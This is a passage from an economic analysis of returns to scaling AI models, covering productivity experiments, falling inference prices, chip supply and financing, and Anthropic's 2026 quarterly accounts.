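Parameter counts exaggerate this change, though. The smaller model, Llama 3, has about 1/22 of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of the compute, because it trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. Much of the reduction in size came from training for longer. A fivefold saving in compute within a year is still impressive, and it supports Hooker's view that better methods matter more than people assume. But a company can also apply better methods to a large model, so her examples don't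 show that large models are a waste of money.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, once forecast what larger budgets would do for the share of AI-written programs that pass their tests:

| Computing budget | Programs that pass |
|---|---|
| $10 million | about 65% |
| $100 million | about 75% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | about 90% |

On this forecast, the last ten percentage points cost $999 billion, but the forecast is already out of date. Benaich (2026) reports in *The State of AI Report 2026* that scores on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks meant to last for years are nearing the maximum within months. He invests in AI companies, but the scores support him. No company has spent anything like a trillion dollars on one model. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That much compute would cost about $140 million on rented H100s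 at $2 an hour each, running at 40% of their maximum speed. CSET's curve predicts a score of little more than 75% for that budget.

CSET had already seen why this might happen. Record scores at the time were above its own curve because people had found better ways to use existing models, and it warned that ingenuity could achieve more than investment. In a recent case described by Benaich, researchers changed the tools, context and feedback available to the Chinese model GLM-5.1, and its success rate on 100 software problems rose from 52.5% to 65.5% with no further training. That 13-point gain is larger than CSET expected from ten times the budget. CSET's forecast was a reasonable estimate of the gains from spending alone, but methods also improved.

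### Experiments with professionals

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, has directly tested whether models with more training compute make people more productive. Merali's first experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), gave 300 professional translators 1,800 tasks and assigned them one of 13 models or no model. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute made translators 12.3% faster and raised their earnings per minute by 16.1%. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

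In a second paper, also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) repeated the test with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each did a typical work task, such as revising a financial report or analysing an experiment. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an expert graded it at least 5 out of 7. Access to an AI model raised base earnings per minute by 81%.

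Newer models helped more. Each year of progress cut the time per task by about 8%, and Merali attributes a little over half of this to compute and the rest to better methods. The evidence for that split is weak. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with 6% less time per task, but the result wasn't statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.31). By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with anything from a 16% reduction to a 6% increase.

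These gains are much smaller than the tenfold growth that Altman's argument needs. Even at the translators' rate, doubling earnings per minute would take between four and five tenfold increases in compute. But the experiments measure only how much a better model adds to work people already do with AI. Its total value also depends on how many people use it and how many new kinds of work it can do. If a model provides 16% more value per user and reaches nine times as many users, its total value is more than ten times that of the previous model.

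Merali's most surprising result concerns quality. On tasks that needed no outside tools, these were the average grades out of 7:

| Who did the work | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.52 |
| People with any of the models | about 4.35 |
| The strongest models alone | above 6.0 |

Each tenfold increase in compute raised the grade by 0.51 points when models worked alone, but made no difference when people used the models. People improved the weakest models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse. Merali suggests that they aimed for a fixed standard and stopped there. That can't be the whole explanation, because the average grade was below the 5 needed for a bonus, so many people gave up money by changing the draft. They may not have recognized that the draft was better than their own work.

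The tasks were short and participants had only a text chatbot, so the results may not apply to agents that use tools. On tasks that needed other tools, the yearly improvement was about 5% and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Bottlenecks in adoption

Many economists expect AI's value to grow slowly however capable the models become, because the work AI can't help with limits the gains. Suppose a project takes ten hours and AI can help with four of them. Even if AI does those four hours of work instantly, the project still takes six hours, and output per hour rises by only two thirds. A better model can't improve on that until it can do some of the other six hours of work.

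Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, turned this kind of reasoning into a forecast in 2024 by multiplying four numbers. Merali used the same approach with new inputs and reached a much higher figure. The last column of this table corrects one of those inputs:

| | Acemoglu | Merali | Merali, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI can affect | 19.9% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 100% | 100% |
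| Saving on each task | 27% | 175% | 64% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 19.9% | 7.2% |

The 175% is the increase in output per hour that Merali projects for the middle of the decade. Acemoglu's formula uses the share of labour cost saved, which can't exceed 100%. If workers produce 2.75 times as much per hour, each task takes 64% less time, so the saving is at most 64%. The difference hardly matters when the numbers are small, but here correcting for it cuts the forecast by almost two thirds.

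Most of the remaining disagreement with Acemoglu is over the second row. He assumed that automation would be worth its cost for only 23% of the affected tasks, while Merali assumes that AI costs almost nothing compared with wages. Merali's assumption looks better for short tasks in late 2026, given how far prices have fallen. Both forecasts hold the share of affected tasks at 19.9% for ten years, which leaves out the new kinds of work that better models can take on, so Merali thinks the true gain could be higher.

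### When AI does the whole job

The bottleneck changes when no professional has to rework the output. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects to test how often AI agents produce such work. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent matched a professional's standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

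To see what this is worth to a client, suppose that a freelancer charges $500 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking the result costs $60. The client tries the AI first and hires the freelancer if it fails. With these invented prices, the average saving per project is:

| AI success rate | Average saving |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | −$67.50 |
| 21% | $25 |
| 41.3% | $126.50 |
| 80% | $320 |
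| 100% | $420 |

Trying the AI wastes money when its success rate is 2.5%, and starts to save money at 16%. When the success rate roughly doubles, from 21% to 41.3%, the saving grows fivefold. Value can therefore grow much faster than ability, as Altman claims, when a model has just become good enough to be worth trying.

The same table shows why value may not keep growing faster than cost. From 41.3%, even a perfect agent could raise the saving only another 3.3-fold. To sustain the trend, developers would need to keep finding new kinds of work in which models are just crossing the threshold. There may be many, since different jobs have different thresholds, but a single benchmark can't show how many. The 41.3% result is also reported without a price, and a client who pays for high effort may save less than in this example.

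### How fast prices are falling

Altman's claim that the cost of using AI falls tenfold each year has held up well on benchmarks. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarize an Epoch AI study that tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a science exam, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question.

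The price of a given level of performance falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, by about 66% a quarter. Two years later, it falls by about 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a model that can do something no other model can, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

One reader, Nils Lehr, objected that investors may be subsidizing the low prices. Subsidies could affect the prices of individual products, but they can't explain a 13-fold fall every year. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Anthropic could have covered its operating loss by charging about 3% more, if its customers had bought the same amount.

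In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower decline, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of the same model fell by about 10% a year, while the price adjusted for quality roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens as each token became cheaper.

Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from what they track. Roodman and Bye pick the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, whereas Zhu follows prices across the market. A buyer who is content with last year's performance can save a great deal by switching models, while one who always wants the best answer may save nothing. Zhu's estimate is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Excluding benchmarks that models may have seen in training barely altered the ranking of models, but it changed the yearly rate by two thirds.

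Neither study includes the cost of checking an answer. Another of Roodman and Bye's readers, Mira, expects the full price of dependable work to fall much more slowly, because it includes failed attempts and paying the person who approves the result. In the freelance example, cutting the price of an AI attempt from $20 to zero lowers the success rate needed only from 16% to 12%, because checking the result still costs $60.

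### Whether chips and money can keep growing

Even if every step is worth its cost, someone has to make and finance the chips. Juniewicz and You (2026) calculate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI, the rate was about sixfold in 2023. Growth shows some signs of slowing further, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

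Chips are also getting better at running finished models. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares that increase in the capacity to run AI agents with a 2.6-fold rise in raw computing power. Even so, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, as Sevilla (2026) reports in *Is a compute crunch coming?*

The leading AI companies have been increasing their spending faster than the world adds chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. For now, the companies can do this by taking a larger share of the chips, because most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's estimates. But a company that buys 10% of new chips would need all of them within five years if its purchases grew fourfold a year and the total grew 2.5-fold.

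After that, spending on AI could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI notes that investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding up that investment would take dramatic economic changes. If each dollar buys 40% more computing power every year, spending must grow 1.8-fold a year to keep capacity growing at its present pace of 2.5-fold. In three years, $1 trillion would become $5.7 trillion, or around 5% of world output.

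Large technology companies used to pay for data centres mostly from their own earnings. In June 2026, an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The difference would have to come from savings, lenders or shareholders.

The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that this borrowing is adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products, so some of the chip maker's sales depend on its own investment. If one company in the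 circle gets into trouble, the others lose both a customer and an investment. The Bank also thought share prices still looked overvalued on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

Current revenue is far below current investment. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives annualized revenue of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Together, that is about a tenth of the $1 trillion invested. This comparison overstates the gap, because chips last several years and other companies use many of them.

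Stewart also reports an estimate that the chips shipped through 2027 could run enough frontier-model agents nonstop to match the working hours of 140 to 720 million full-time employees. At the low end, at 2,000 hours a year per employee, the agents' work would have to sell for about $3.60 an hour to bring in $1 trillion a year. That is cheap for skilled work, but nobody knows whether customers will want that much of it, or how much useful work an agent does in an hour.

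### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published detailed figures in November 2026, before its planned stock market listing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports these results:

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | about 144% | about 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
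| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Revenue grew about 12-fold in a year, from $1.4 billion. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to You. This is the best evidence for Altman's third claim, because revenue grew about three times as much as the main cost.

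Anthropic's revenue may have grown for reasons other than better models. Customers may have been learning to use abilities that models already had, or switching from its competitors, but neither can multiply revenue by 12 every year.

Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss is weaker evidence against further scaling than it looks. The company attributes it mainly to compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. This compute cost $5 billion, about half of the quarter's spending on compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The $23.3 billion net loss came mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are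 loans that can turn into shares.

The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and the donations, so it is a better guide to the business. It implies that costs rose by about 54% in the quarter while revenue rose by 47%. One quarter doesn't establish a trend, but if costs keep rising faster than revenue, the company will eventually lose money on this measure too.

Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) adds that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, but Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The remaining commitments, about $825 billion, equal about 12 years of revenue at the same rate. Long contracts should make compute cheaper,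 but they oblige Anthropic to keep paying even if revenue stops growing.

The accounts don't separate the cost of training each model from the income it brings in, so an outsider can't calculate whether any particular model has paid for itself. The table based on Altman's argument would require that calculation.

### Returns to companies and to society

Altman's third claim is about value to society, but his conclusion is about investment, which depends on what investors get back. He points out the difference himself in *Three Observations*, where he compares AI to the transistor. Transistors ended up in almost every part of the economy and their gains are very widely distributed, but people don't think much about transistor companies.

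Falling prices have the same effect in AI. Suppose a task is worth $10 to a customer and at first only one company's model can do it, for $8. The customer gains $2. If competition then lowers the price by 66% a quarter, as Roodman and Bye found for new levels of performance, the price is about 31 cents after three quarters and the customer gains $9.69. The task is still worth $10, but nearly all of that value now goes to the customer.

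If customers bought the same number of tasks every quarter, the company would earn in the first three months two thirds of all the revenue it would ever get from this ability. Use would have to triple every quarter to keep revenue level. Altman expects lower prices to lead to much more use. According to Nolan's report on Anthropic's accounts, price reductions and discounts cost the company about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but growth in use more than made up for it.

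A new model can therefore be a bad investment for its developer and still be good for society. The reverse can also happen. If a developer spends $10 billion on a slightly better model and wins $20 billion of business from a competitor, while customers gain only $1 billion, the developer profits but society has spent $10 billion to gain $1 billion. The closer the leading models are in quality, the more of the spending may be of this kind.

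Some of the costs also fall on people outside the industry. If AI companies can't repay what they or their suppliers have borrowed, lenders, pension funds and perhaps taxpayers bear the losses. The data centres and published research would still exist, and customers could go on using them cheaply, even though the investors who paid for them had lost money.
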